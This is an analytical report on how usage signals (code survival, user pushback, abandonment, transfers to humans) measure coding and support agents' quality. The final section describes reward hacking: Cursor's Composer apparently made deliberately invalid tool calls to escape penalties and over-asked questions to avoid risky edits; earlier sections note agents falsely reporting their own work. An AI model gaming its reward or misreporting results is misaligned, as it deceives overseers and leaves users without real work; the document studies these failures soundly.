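All these comparisons depend on knowing which lines an agent wrote. SWE-chat includes the agent's own edits, though Baumann and colleagues warn that changes can be misattributed when the user and the agent edit a file at the same time. Other researchers have to rely on labels. AIDev identifies an agent's pull request by the name of its branch (a separate line of work in the project), the account that opened it or a note naming the agent as co-author. Xia and Miller looked for agents' names and email addresses in commits.

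Labels that credit code to an agent or a human can be wrong in both directions. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. The agent had made substantial changes in 88.9% of them, but in about a quarter of those cases a human had too. Another 6.2% were human work. They also checked 200 supposedly human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI-written code or descriptions. About 21% came from automation bots, mostly ones that update third-party components, but these bots added so few lines that excluding them hardly changed the results.

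An audit of public records can't find code that a programmer copied from a chatbot without saying so. That code is counted as human, which makes human and agent code look more alike than they are. If 10% of the lines counted as human come from agents and are deleted as often as other agent lines, the measured gap in deletion rates will be 10% smaller than the real one.

The labels can distort other measurements. Rahman and Shihab used keywords to identify commits meant to prevent future problems, including "auth" for work on logins. When the search matched parts of words, "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the note that agents add to their commits. With that search, 29.7% of changes to agent code appeared preventive, compared with 3.9% when only whole words counted.

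### Why good code disappears and bad code stays

Programmers often delete or rewrite code that works, either to reorganize it without changing what it does (refactoring) or to drop a feature because plans have changed. Most line counts also treat a renamed variable as a modification. Rahman and colleagues tried ignoring changes to names, values and formatting, but this can hide real corrections. In their example, an edit renames a variable and changes a price multiplier from 0.9 to 0.8. If 0.9 was a mistake, their method leaves out the fix.

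Sometimes an agent removes the code, rather than a person. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that wrote the faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the verified fixes. A user may have noticed the bug and asked for the fix, or another program may have reported it. Although the project's history shows who changed the code, it often doesn't show who was dissatisfied with it.

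Code can also survive for bad reasons. Rahman and Shihab point out that programmers tend to avoid editing code they didn't write, and that defects in that code may not have surfaced yet. A tangled payment module may stay untouched for a year because everyone is afraid of breaking it. Other code may last because it sits in a file nobody opens.

Whether code survives depends a great deal on which file it is in. Rahman and Shihab tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change again. Using only a file's size and its number of recent changes, they could rank a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with about 70% when they used the words in the code. Differences in the files' histories also accounted for about a quarter of the agents' survival advantage. An agent that works mostly on files that rarely change will therefore have a better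 survival rate than an equally good one that works on the busiest files.

### Which time window suits which failure

| When to look | Failures that may show up | Other things that affect the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At the commit | The agent misread the request, or the result visibly doesn't work | Discarded experiments, temporary scripts, users who commit without reading |
| At the merge | The change fails tests or breaks the project's rules | Duplicates, inactivity, merges without human review |
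| In the first month | Bugs that appear in ordinary use | Planned follow-up work on a new feature |
| After several months | Bugs that need rare conditions, designs that are hard to build on | Refactoring, changed plans, files that nobody opens |

People find many ordinary bugs quickly, so the first month is a good time to look for them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made in the first 30 days came in the first week. Cursor's reward for edits that persist relies mostly on feedback from the first hour, so it will miss many of these bugs.

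A short window can also miss differences that take time to develop. In Rahman and Shihab's data, the hazard ratio for agent code was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterward. A two-week churn figure would have shown almost no difference between agent and human code.

Keeping code for any length of time doesn't show that it is secure, because a security flaw can stay in working code until an attacker finds it. To check for flaws, a developer has to scan the code or have an expert read it.

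Another drawback of long windows is that agents change faster than the evidence comes in. The lines of code that Rahman and Shihab followed entered their projects between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results describe agents that are now well over a year old. If a developer waits six months to judge an agent's code, the agent's users may have long since moved to a newer model.

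## Whether corrections, repeated requests and angry messages show failure

A user who dislikes an agent's work can say so in the next message, and often says why, whereas a defect in code may take months to surface. To count such messages as evidence of failure, a developer needs software that recognizes them and needs to know how often the agent is at fault when users push back.

### Four ways to detect a complaint

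The cheapest way to detect frustration is to check messages against a word list. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that it scans users' messages for signs of frustration. Kim (2026) quotes the list, which includes swear words, "awful", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, confirmed that Anthropic puts the results on a dashboard as one sign of whether people are having a good experience, according to Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*. Kim told Scientific American that a match doesn't change how Claude responds, and that using a language model instead would be costly at Claude Code's scale.

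Software can also detect users repeating themselves by comparing each message with the previous one. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) uses two measures of similarity, but applies them to agents' search queries rather than users' messages. The first, word overlap, is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The second uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the two lists are.

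A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative, or as expressing a particular emotion. An LLM judge follows written instructions about what counts as a complaint, and usually also reads the earlier conversation.

Each method has typical errors. The examples for word lists and word overlap are invented, and the others are based on real conversations.

| Method | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
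| Word list | "Rewrite the awful error message on the login page." The user is criticizing old text. | "That's the wrong file again." |
| Word overlap | "Run the tests for the login page", then "Run the tests for the signup page". The overlap is 5/7, but the second request is new. | "The total is wrong", then "I still see the pre-discount price at checkout". The overlap is 1/11, but the complaint is the same. |
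| Sentiment classifier | The system apologizes, and the classifier reads the apology as a sign of the user's mood. | A user calmly asks again for a person after the system has failed to transfer them. |
| LLM judge | A user answers "no" to one proposed appointment after another, and the judge takes this for frustration. | A user asks how to get to the next page. It sounds like an ordinary question, but the agent didn't build the separate pages the user wanted. |

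In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of detecting user frustration on 555 real conversations with their company's system for booking appointments and transferring calls. Three experts decided which users were frustrated, so precision and recall measure how well each method detected frustration, not failure.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
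|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The results imply that users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations, or roughly 180. The word list therefore caught only one or two of these, too few for its perfect precision to show that it is reliable. The classifier that read whole conversations must have flagged about nine in ten of all conversations, and it was no more precise than picking conversations at random.

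These users averaged about three words per message, so there was little for a word list to match. Programmers write more and may swear more, but neither Kim nor Cherny gives accuracy figures for Claude Code's list. GPT-4o did much better, although adding two examples to its instructions raised its precision to 0.92 and cut its recall to 0.66. Newer models may avoid this trade-off.

Detecting a user's dissatisfaction doesn't show that the agent caused it. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which an LLM judge looks for corrections, repetition and negative sentiment, and other models then trace the complaint to an error in the agent's instructions or reference material. The test used 60 artificial conversations with dissatisfied users, and a planted error caused the dissatisfaction in every one, so the test can't show how often real users are dissatisfied when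 there is no such error.

### Sentiment in programmers' messages at Google

Nam and colleagues drew their 372 programmers at random from Google employees who had made more than 10 requests to the coding assistant. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate every message after the first in a conversation, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and used each rating to measure how the programmer felt about the assistant's previous reply. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger. So when it rated a message negative, a second step separated the programmer's own words from the error text and rated only the programmer's words.

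About 7% of all turns were rated negative in sentiment and 1% positive. Together that is more than 13 times the share of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a positive or negative sentiment rating, but the two tended to agree.

To check the software's accuracy, two of the researchers labeled samples of 50 messages per class by hand, with the surrounding conversation in view. Its labels matched theirs for 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones.

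The figure for neutral messages matters most because they make up about 75% of all turns. If a quarter of them really expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the software missed a reaction in about 19% of turns, more than twice the share in which it found one. That estimate is rough because it is based on 50 messages, and the researchers may have been unable to judge some of those counted as mismatches.

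Nam and colleagues labeled whether the user seemed satisfied and deliberately didn't judge whether the assistant's reply was correct. Sentiment was also only weakly related to whether people kept using the product. The correlation between a programmer's average sentiment in one four-week period and their return in the next was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation. They recommend using sentiment mainly to find conversations worth reading.

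### How the definition of a complaint changes the count

Estimates of how often users complain vary widely, even for the same collection of chats. *WildReward* used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative and 82% neutral. Liu and colleagues labeled follow-up messages by hand and found feedback in more than half of them, most of it negative. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counted conversations instead of messages and found feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations.

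Part of the difference comes from follow-up questions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while *WildReward* counts questions related to the previous reply as neutral. These questions make up about 14% of its neutral messages, and counting them all as negative would raise its share of negative messages from 17% to about 28%.

Researchers who study programmers also classify similar messages differently. In their guidelines, Nam and colleagues count "Why did you use a deprecated library?" as a sign of dissatisfaction. Baumann and colleagues told their LLM judge to treat "why did you use a list here?" as an ordinary question, but to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as pushback, although the user has only changed their mind.

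### Checking the evidence for 29,896 breakdowns

Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the programmer visibly pushed back. They used GPT-5.4 to extract 29,896 possible breakdowns from 20,574 sessions, with quotations as evidence. After finding recurring mistakes in a sample of 100, they had GPT-5.4 check whether the quotations supported each claim, and only 16,118 cases (54%) passed.

In 42% of the rejected cases, the model mostly applied its own standards of good behavior. For example, it criticized an agent for doing something unrequested when the programmer hadn't objected. In the other 58%, the model blamed the agent for something that couldn't be confirmed from the log. It might claim that the agent never carried out a task it could have done outside the recorded chat, or left work unfinished when the session had simply ended.

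The check needed detailed definitions of these mistakes. When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions in a test, the check kept 74% of cases instead of 56%, and 27 of the 30 additional cases they read were false alarms. With the full instructions, two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 kept cases to be genuine. Counting every case from the first pass would have nearly doubled the number of breakdowns.

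The most common type of breakdown was the violation of an explicit instruction (38%), followed by misread intent (27%), false reports about the agent's own work (23%) and faulty code (18%). A breakdown could belong to more than one type. Tang and colleagues warn that programmers may fix small bugs themselves without telling the agent, but are more likely to write to it when it breaks an instruction. The ranking therefore reflects what programmers complain about, which may differ from what agents most often get wrong.

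The cause was impossible to determine in 27% of all cases, but in about half of the cases involving faulty code or a false report. For example, when a programmer writes that an upload failed, the developer learns what went wrong but may need the project's files to find out why. In 90.5% of breakdowns, the only losses were effort and trust, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 cases.

### Pushback in sessions that end well

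In SWE-chat's September version, an LLM judge classified users as pushing back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code, and the rate was similar whether the agent wrote all the committed code or none of it. The concept of pushback is fairly clear, since two people who labeled the same 90 messages agreed on 94% of them. But the judge was right only 79% of the time, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all its errors were false alarms, to about 67%, if they were all misses.

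Yet 87.5% of SWE-chat's sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. If the other 12.5% of sessions contained 12.5% of the prompts, and users pushed back after every prompt in them, nearly three quarters of all pushback would still have occurred in sessions that scored 50 or more. That share would be lower if the low-scoring sessions were unusually long. A session can also score 50 with an unfinished part or a known defect, and SWE-chat leaves out abandoned sessions. But the scores are this high even though the judge was instructed to count repeated corrections against the agent.

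Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that much pushback isn't a response to failure. They found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, about 70% of which came from SWE-chat's April version. The pushback rate they cite for that version is 41%, about eight times as high. Some of the gap could arise because one breakdown can provoke several complaints and because Tang and colleagues kept only well-supported cases, but Baumann and colleagues' broader definition probably explains part of it.

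Even when a user pushes back against a real mistake, the work often continues normally. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted to deploy new code, and the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's system didn't accept. The user reported the error, and the agent decided to run the commands separately.

Users push back more on some kinds of work than on others. In one large group of prompts about the look and behavior of user interfaces, they pushed back 74% of the time. People often can't describe exactly how a page should look until they see a version of it, so several rounds of correction may be the normal way to design one.

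### When pushback marks a failed session

Pushback is more worrying when the user has to repeat a correction. Baumann and colleagues describe a session that scored 10 out of 100, in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting after the user had pointed out the mistake. An agent that needs one correction may have lacked information. If it then repeats the mistake, it has failed to use information it already had, unless the correction was unclear.

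Escalation is another warning sign. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, an agent's change to a login system destroyed user data. The programmer swore at the agent, then swore again when its next change risked deleting the data a second time. Claude Code's word list would have matched the first message, which contains "dumbass", but not the second, which used different insults. The programmer then told the agent to stop changing anything and only plan a recovery. Restricting the agent in this way is better evidence of failure than the swearing because it doesn't depend on how the programmer talks.

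A session also looks like a failure if the agent never recovers from the problem, but logs rarely show whether it did. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of breakdowns, because users report problems more often than they confirm that something now works. Silence after the last complaint is therefore weak evidence of failure. The repair probably succeeded if the user goes on to build on the repaired work, and probably failed if the same complaint returns in the next session.

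Breakdowns tend to recur. Of the sessions that followed a session with a breakdown in the same project, 52% also had one, compared with 34% of other sessions. Some of the repeat breakdowns may be old problems the agent never fixed, but a difficult project or a demanding user would produce the same pattern.

No one seems to have measured how precisely repetition, escalation or lack of recovery identifies failed sessions. SWE-chat's success scores can't be used to test this, because they are already partly based on these reactions.

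### The same request again, a new wording and a new answer

A request repeated word for word is strong evidence of failure when the agent hasn't yet done what the user asked, as in the README case. But some requests are meant to be repeated. A programmer may write "Run the tests" after every edit, and each time it is a new task. Before counting a repeat as a complaint, a developer should check whether the agent completed the earlier request and whether the project has changed since.

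Users may also repeat themselves more often in real use than in tests. About 8% of the messages in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' data were near-repeats, compared with 2.1% in a research dataset from a controlled setting. The researchers suggest that test participants tolerate more mistakes because they don't really need the appointment or booking.

A reworded request is harder to interpret. *Agentic Search in the Wild* distinguishes near-repeats from queries that add a condition, drop one or move to another aspect of the topic, and the same distinctions help with users' messages. If a user writes "Make the header smaller" and then "Make the header smaller on phones", the second message adds a condition that the agent couldn't have known. If the second message is instead "The header, not the title", the agent has ignored something in the original request. Word overlap is misleading here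 because it is higher for the harmless pair (0.67) than for the pair that shows a failure (0.33).

Many chat products also let users press a button to regenerate an answer. The log then shows a second answer to the same request, but no message explaining why the user wanted it. The first answer may have been bad, or the user may have wanted another version to choose from. Nam and colleagues suggest checking whether frequent regeneration correlates with negative sentiment, but they didn't test this.

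When a user regenerates an answer, the developer gets two attempts at the same request, which is rare in agent logs. If the user keeps the second answer, it was probably better than the first. If they go back to the first, that answer can't have been very bad. For a coding agent, the comparison is fair only if the product undoes the first attempt's edits before the second begins.

### Users who complain differently

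The word list Kim quotes contains only English expressions, so it will miss most complaints in other languages. A translated list would still miss polite or matter-of-fact complaints. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a programmer asked in Chinese for a complete check of a feature, and the agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The programmer replied with only an error message from the feature.

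Nam and colleagues start from the theory that people unconsciously apply social norms to computers. If they do, users with different norms may react differently to the same failure. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in each of two offices, and users swear after 20 of the failures in the first office and 2 in the second. A dashboard that counts swearing as failure will show ten times as many failures in the first office.

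A user's skill has a similar effect. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user in SWE-chat an expert nitpicker, someone who has a stable goal and makes precise corrections. Such a user may push back ten times in a session that ends well, while a user with vaguer standards may accept a worse result without comment. This fits Potts and Sudhof's finding that failures are much more often visible when the user is skilled.

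These habits are fairly stable. Baumann and colleagues assigned each user the type that fit most of their sessions, and on average that type matched 74.5% of the user's sessions, though some matches would occur by chance. A developer can so compare users with their own past behavior. A sudden run of corrections from someone who rarely makes any is more informative than the usual number from a nitpicker. For users who never complain, the developer still has to read a sample of unflagged sessions. Each language should have its own sample, because an English word list would miss complaints in Japanese and make the agent look better in that language.

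## What abandoned sessions and requests for a human show

Many disappointed users leave without complaining. Users who got what they came for also leave, so a failed session can end the same way as a successful one.

*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an AI for advice on a purchase. In 49 of them, the user sent no later message about it. In the other 18, no user said they had bought something or decided not to. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but may have booked something else. The paper notes that the outcome is unknown in all 67 cases, so they don't show a sales rate of 0%.

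People also rarely tell human staff whether their problem was solved. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) studied 70,662 support chats between a food delivery company's customers and its staff. Only 5,145 chats (7%) ended with a clear sign that the problem was solved, such as a thank-you. In 93%, the researchers couldn't tell how the chat had ended.

### Good abandonment

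Users sometimes leave a search without clicking or searching again because the results page gave them what they needed. For example, someone who searches for the weather in New York can read the forecast at the top of the page and leave. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls this good abandonment and argues that search companies, which used to count a search without a click as a failure, were mistaken.

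Li and colleagues read abandoned searches from Google's logs in three countries and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered them. The share it could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These are upper limits on the share actually answered, because the real page often lacked the answer, for instance to a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport. Of the searches an ideal page could have answered, the real page clearly or possibly answered 56% on computers and 70% on phones.

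Some people abandon a session for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they were leaving as they left, and found this in one in five cases.

AI-written answers on the results page give people even less reason to click. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of whole search sessions. They rated 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches as successful, so treating abandonment as failure would have mislabeled more than half of them. They rated 6.5% of searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included a disproportionate number of difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches.

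Good abandonment also happens with agents. A coding agent may finish a job in the background, and the user may check the result in the project without writing back. Other users leave because they have learned enough to continue alone, which Anthropic also found to be a reason for some interruptions. The most common specific purpose of prompts in SWE-chat is to understand existing code (18.2%), and a programmer who gets a good explanation may have no reason to reply.

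Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, asked 26 students to submit ChatGPT conversations over two weeks and to report the purpose of each and how it had gone. The students reported failure 2.5 times as often in conversations with several turns as in those with a single exchange. This is a reason to be careful with Potts and Sudhof's walkaway label, since a conversation that stops after one reply may well have succeeded. However, the students chose which conversations to submit, so they may have left out some they quickly gave up on.

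### Sessions missing from the average

Abandonment also distorts averages when abandoned sessions never enter the data. SWE-chat, for example, includes only sessions that led to a commit. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. If abandoned sessions make up a share *a* of all sessions and each deserves a score of zero, then

true average = (1 − *a*) × 73.2

where 73.2 is the average success score of the recorded sessions.

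| Abandoned share of all sessions | Average success score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows what share of sessions is missing, and scoring them all zero is pessimistic because some may have gone well. For example, the data could also be missing sessions in which a programmer asks how a piece of code works, gets a good answer and commits nothing. If 20% of sessions were missing and they averaged 50, the true average would be 68.6.

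Leaving out abandoned sessions can even reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose one agent averages 73 in its recorded sessions and users abandon 10% of all its sessions, while another averages 78 and users abandon 30%. If abandoned sessions are scored at zero, the first agent averages about 66 and the second about 55. The second looks better in the recorded data only because more of its failures are missing.

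Companies that offer chat support have a related problem with customers who leave while waiting for staff. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, write that, as far as they know, all companies count these customers as served, which makes the service look better than it is. At one telecommunications company, customers in 24.4% of conversations wrote while waiting and then never replied to the staff member. A model using the conversation text classified 51.8% of these customers as having left and the rest as served. The researchers note that automated phone menus have the same problem, because a caller who hangs up may have heard the answer or given up.

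### Cues that separate the two endings

Before looking for cues, a developer has to decide when a user has left. Hwang and colleagues end a session after 30 minutes without activity, while Li and colleagues wait 24 hours for another click or search. A programmer who checks the agent's work after a two-hour break would count as having abandoned the session under the first rule but not the second.

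What users do just before they leave can help show whether they left satisfied. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people look up facts on a phone, such as a sports score, and rate their satisfaction. Time spent on the results page didn't correlate with satisfaction, and more swiping was only weakly linked to dissatisfaction. A model that combined many touch and reading cues told good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy.

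Hwang and colleagues' model checks whether users spent time on the results page, scrolled little and didn't reword the search. Its accuracy was about 68% with successes and failures weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an older rule.

A session that ends after the tests pass and the user commits the code probably went better than one that ends after three failed tool calls. The text of the conversation is also useful evidence. In the food-delivery chats, Castellanos and colleagues found that a language model trained on the text recognized completed services better than any model based on message timing. Language models given only instructions, without that training, did poorly. An exported log without message text therefore lacks some of the best evidence about how a session ended.

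What users do after leaving may be more informative, though each cue has an innocent explanation:

- **A return with the same task** suggests that the first attempt failed, unless the task is one that recurs. A return for some other task is much weaker evidence, because satisfied users come back too, as most of Ren and Ahn's users did within a week of a success.
- **A switch to another tool** suggests dissatisfaction if the user takes the same request along. One company's log rarely shows this, and people also switch because another model is cheaper or faster.
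- **Work completed by hand** suggests failure if the user replaces the agent's attempt. But in 25% of SWE-chat sessions the user wrote all the committed code, and the agent may only have been there to explain code or find a bug.

Returning users also make it harder to choose between counting sessions and counting tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises users whose conversation isn't working to start a new one with the same information, because models often fail to recover. A user who does this may abandon one session and succeed in the next. A developer who counts sessions will record one failure and one success, while one who counts tasks will record a single success that took two attempts.

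These cues for agents are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them against users' own reasons for leaving.

### Why containment counts people who gave up

In customer service, an escalation is a transfer from the AI agent to a human. Containment means the conversation ends without one. Companies have a reason to want high containment, since every transfer takes staff time.

The containment rate counts everyone who isn't transferred to a human as a success, including those who give up. By contrast, Chen and colleagues use a disengagement signal that covers both abandonment and requests for a human.

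Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's support agent, which solves 600 of their problems. Of the other 400 customers, 300 press a visible button to reach the staff and 100 give up. The shop then hides the button behind several menus, and only 100 customers reach the staff while 300 give up. In both cases, the staff solve 90% of the problems they receive, and half of the customers with an unsolved problem write again within a week.

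| Per 1,000 customers | Visible button | Hidden button |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 300 | 100 |
| Contained conversations | 700 | 900 |
| Problems solved | 870 | 690 |
| Repeat contacts | 65 | 155 |

The containment rate rises from 70% to 90% even though the agent has not improved and 180 fewer customers get help. Repeat contacts reveal only part of the damage, because another 155 customers with unsolved problems never write again. If the shop treats each repeat contact as a new conversation and the agent again keeps it from reaching the staff, that conversation also counts as contained.

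Closing chats too early can have a similar effect. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that the food delivery company's system closed 19% of the chats before the service was complete. They confirmed only 96 cases by hand, because the data had no customer identifiers. They had to look for customers who started a new chat by saying the last one had "timed out" or been cut off, then find the earlier chat about the same problem.

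### What happened after transfers at Alibaba

The best evidence on how transfers turn out comes from a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and one of the researchers works for Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 647 support workers to handle every chat themselves or let an AI agent handle some standard requests under their supervision.

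The researchers compared 11,069 chats that the agent handled with similar chats handled entirely by people. A repeat contact here means the customer wrote again about the same issue within seven days.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 35.0% | No clear difference | −0.86 |
| Software transferred a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
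| Software transferred a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor took over first | 12.3% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |

The largest group of transfers left customers about as well off as if a person had helped them from the start, although the chats took 19% longer. These transfers show what the agent couldn't do, but counting them as failed service would be misleading.

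The contained chats also led to about as many repeat contacts as the human ones, which suggests that the agent solved a similar share of the problems. But customers rated the contained chats much lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Another possibility is that more customers gave up after talking to the agent, which would also keep repeat contacts low.

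Transfers of frustrated customers went worst. These transfers tended to come late in the chat, and afterward the workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The comparison with matched human chats probably exaggerates the harm, because the software had picked out chats that were already going badly, while the human chats may have included many calm customers.

Repeat contacts are a noisy measure. People handled most of the chats in the experiment, and 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue.

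### Needed, avoidable and missed transfers

Researchers have long used requests for a human as a sign of trouble. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) included them among its cues for conversations that had gone badly wrong. But a request in the customer's first message comes before the agent could have failed.

Developers also intend some transfers. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which draws on interviews with a company in the field, reports that developers program chatbots to transfer the customer after a limited number of attempts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Airbnb's support system sends identity checks and other safety-sensitive matters to staff regardless of what the agent decides.

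A transfer to a human is needed if the agent can't or shouldn't handle the request, and avoidable if the agent could have handled it well. A missed transfer is a needed transfer that didn't happen. Two agents can have the same transfer rate but miss different numbers of customers who need a human. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 customers need a human, and each agent transfers 100 customers, a rate of 10%. One agent transfers 90 who need it and 10 who don't, so it misses 10. The other transfers 40 who need it and 60 who don't, so it misses 60.

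An agent's replies about transfers can also be a poor measure of how often users are handed to staff. Airbnb tested a new version of its agent on about half of 2,674 users. Replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49% of turns, and replies transferring users who had asked for one fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the overall rate of handoffs to staff barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

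Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new agent doesn't withhold help. The steady rate is reassuring, but it could include more avoidable handoffs and fewer needed ones. They mention that a guest who has trouble getting into a rental may need a person even though a help article exists. If the agent sends the article and the guest stops writing, the conversation is logged as contained, even if the guest still can't get in.

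To find missed transfers, someone has to read conversations that stayed with the agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent whose developers tracked how much of the work it automated and also had experts review its work. In an A/B test with an automation rate of 80.8%, the experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions they reviewed, compared with 25.9% in the control group. The automation rate alone couldn't have shown whether errors had gone up or down.

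## What happens when agents are optimized to improve the signals

A complaint rate or an automation rate may be a fair guide to an agent's quality until someone optimizes the system to improve that rate. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimization makes a measure stop tracking what it stood for. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The optimizer may be a training program that adjusts a model's weights, a team that releases the best-scoring of several versions, or a designer who moves a button.

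### How a signal comes apart from success

Manheim and Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind the effect in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. All four can affect usage signals.

The simplest problem is selecting on noise. A signal reflects success plus some error, so the version with the best score usually got part of its lead by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 1,000 replies each, and the true complaint rate is 10% for all of them. By chance, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 8.5%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and announces a 15% drop in complaints, the rate will then go back to about 10%.

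How much harm optimizing a signal does depends on the errors in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in the goal, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among them, higher scores can even accompany worse results. In a usage log, a customer's script that automatically accepts thousands of edits a day could cause a huge error.

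Optimization can also push behavior beyond the range where anyone checked the signal. Among agents that ask a question in 3% to 10% of turns, those that ask more may get fewer complaints because they understand the task better. This pattern would be weak evidence about an agent that asks in 80% of turns.

An agent can also change a signal without changing what used to cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A coding agent that commits its own work without being asked would similarly raise the share of its code that reaches a commit.

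Finally, a model can exploit the measuring system itself. The models in the 2022 paper were too weak to do this, but the paper warned that more capable ones might. Cursor's coding model Composer has since learned to do something similar. A model can learn this without planning to, because training makes any behavior that avoids a penalty more likely.

### Broken tool calls and cautious questions

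Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the model was never penalized when a task ended that way.

Some invented scores show why. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. Then

average reward for an honest attempt = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

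A discarded example gets a reward of zero. If the model's chance of success, *p*, is 40%, the reward for an honest attempt averages −0.2, so the model does better by breaking the call and having the example discarded. The same is true for every task where *p* is below 50%.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem, but a chart of the share of examples being discarded could have revealed it.

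In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid overeager editing, but because of a quirk in the reward, Composer could always gain more reward by asking more questions. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

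### One hundred tasks

A hypothetical example shows how much a signal can improve while an agent does less. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and succeeds at 90% of the 60 easy ones and 40% of the 40 hard ones. Users complain about every failed edit, keep every successful one, and never complain when the agent asks a question.

If the agent always edits, it completes 54 easy tasks and 16 hard ones. If it asks questions on the hard tasks without ever editing, it completes only the 54 easy ones. The last column shows an agent that asks questions on the hard tasks and then uses the answers, which raises its success rate on them to 70%.

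| | Always edits | Only asks on hard tasks | Asks, then edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70 | 54 | 82 |
| Complaints | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Share of edits kept | 70% | 90% | 82% |

The agent that avoids hard tasks looks best on complaints and kept edits, although it completes the fewest tasks. The agent that asks useful questions and then does the work comes second on both measures. Both quality measures in Cursor's A/B test, persistent edits and dissatisfied messages, could improve if an agent avoided hard tasks.

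Combining the two measures doesn't necessarily help. If a kept edit scores +1, a complaint scores −1 and an unfinished task scores 0, an agent that always edits gets 40 and one that avoids the hard tasks gets 48. Subtracting a penalty of *c* for each unfinished task lowers the second score to 48 − 40*c*, which is less than 40 if *c* is above 0.2.

The penalty can also be too large. An edit is worth attempting when its average reward, 2*p* − 1, is better than −*c*, which means

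*p* > (1 − *c*) / 2

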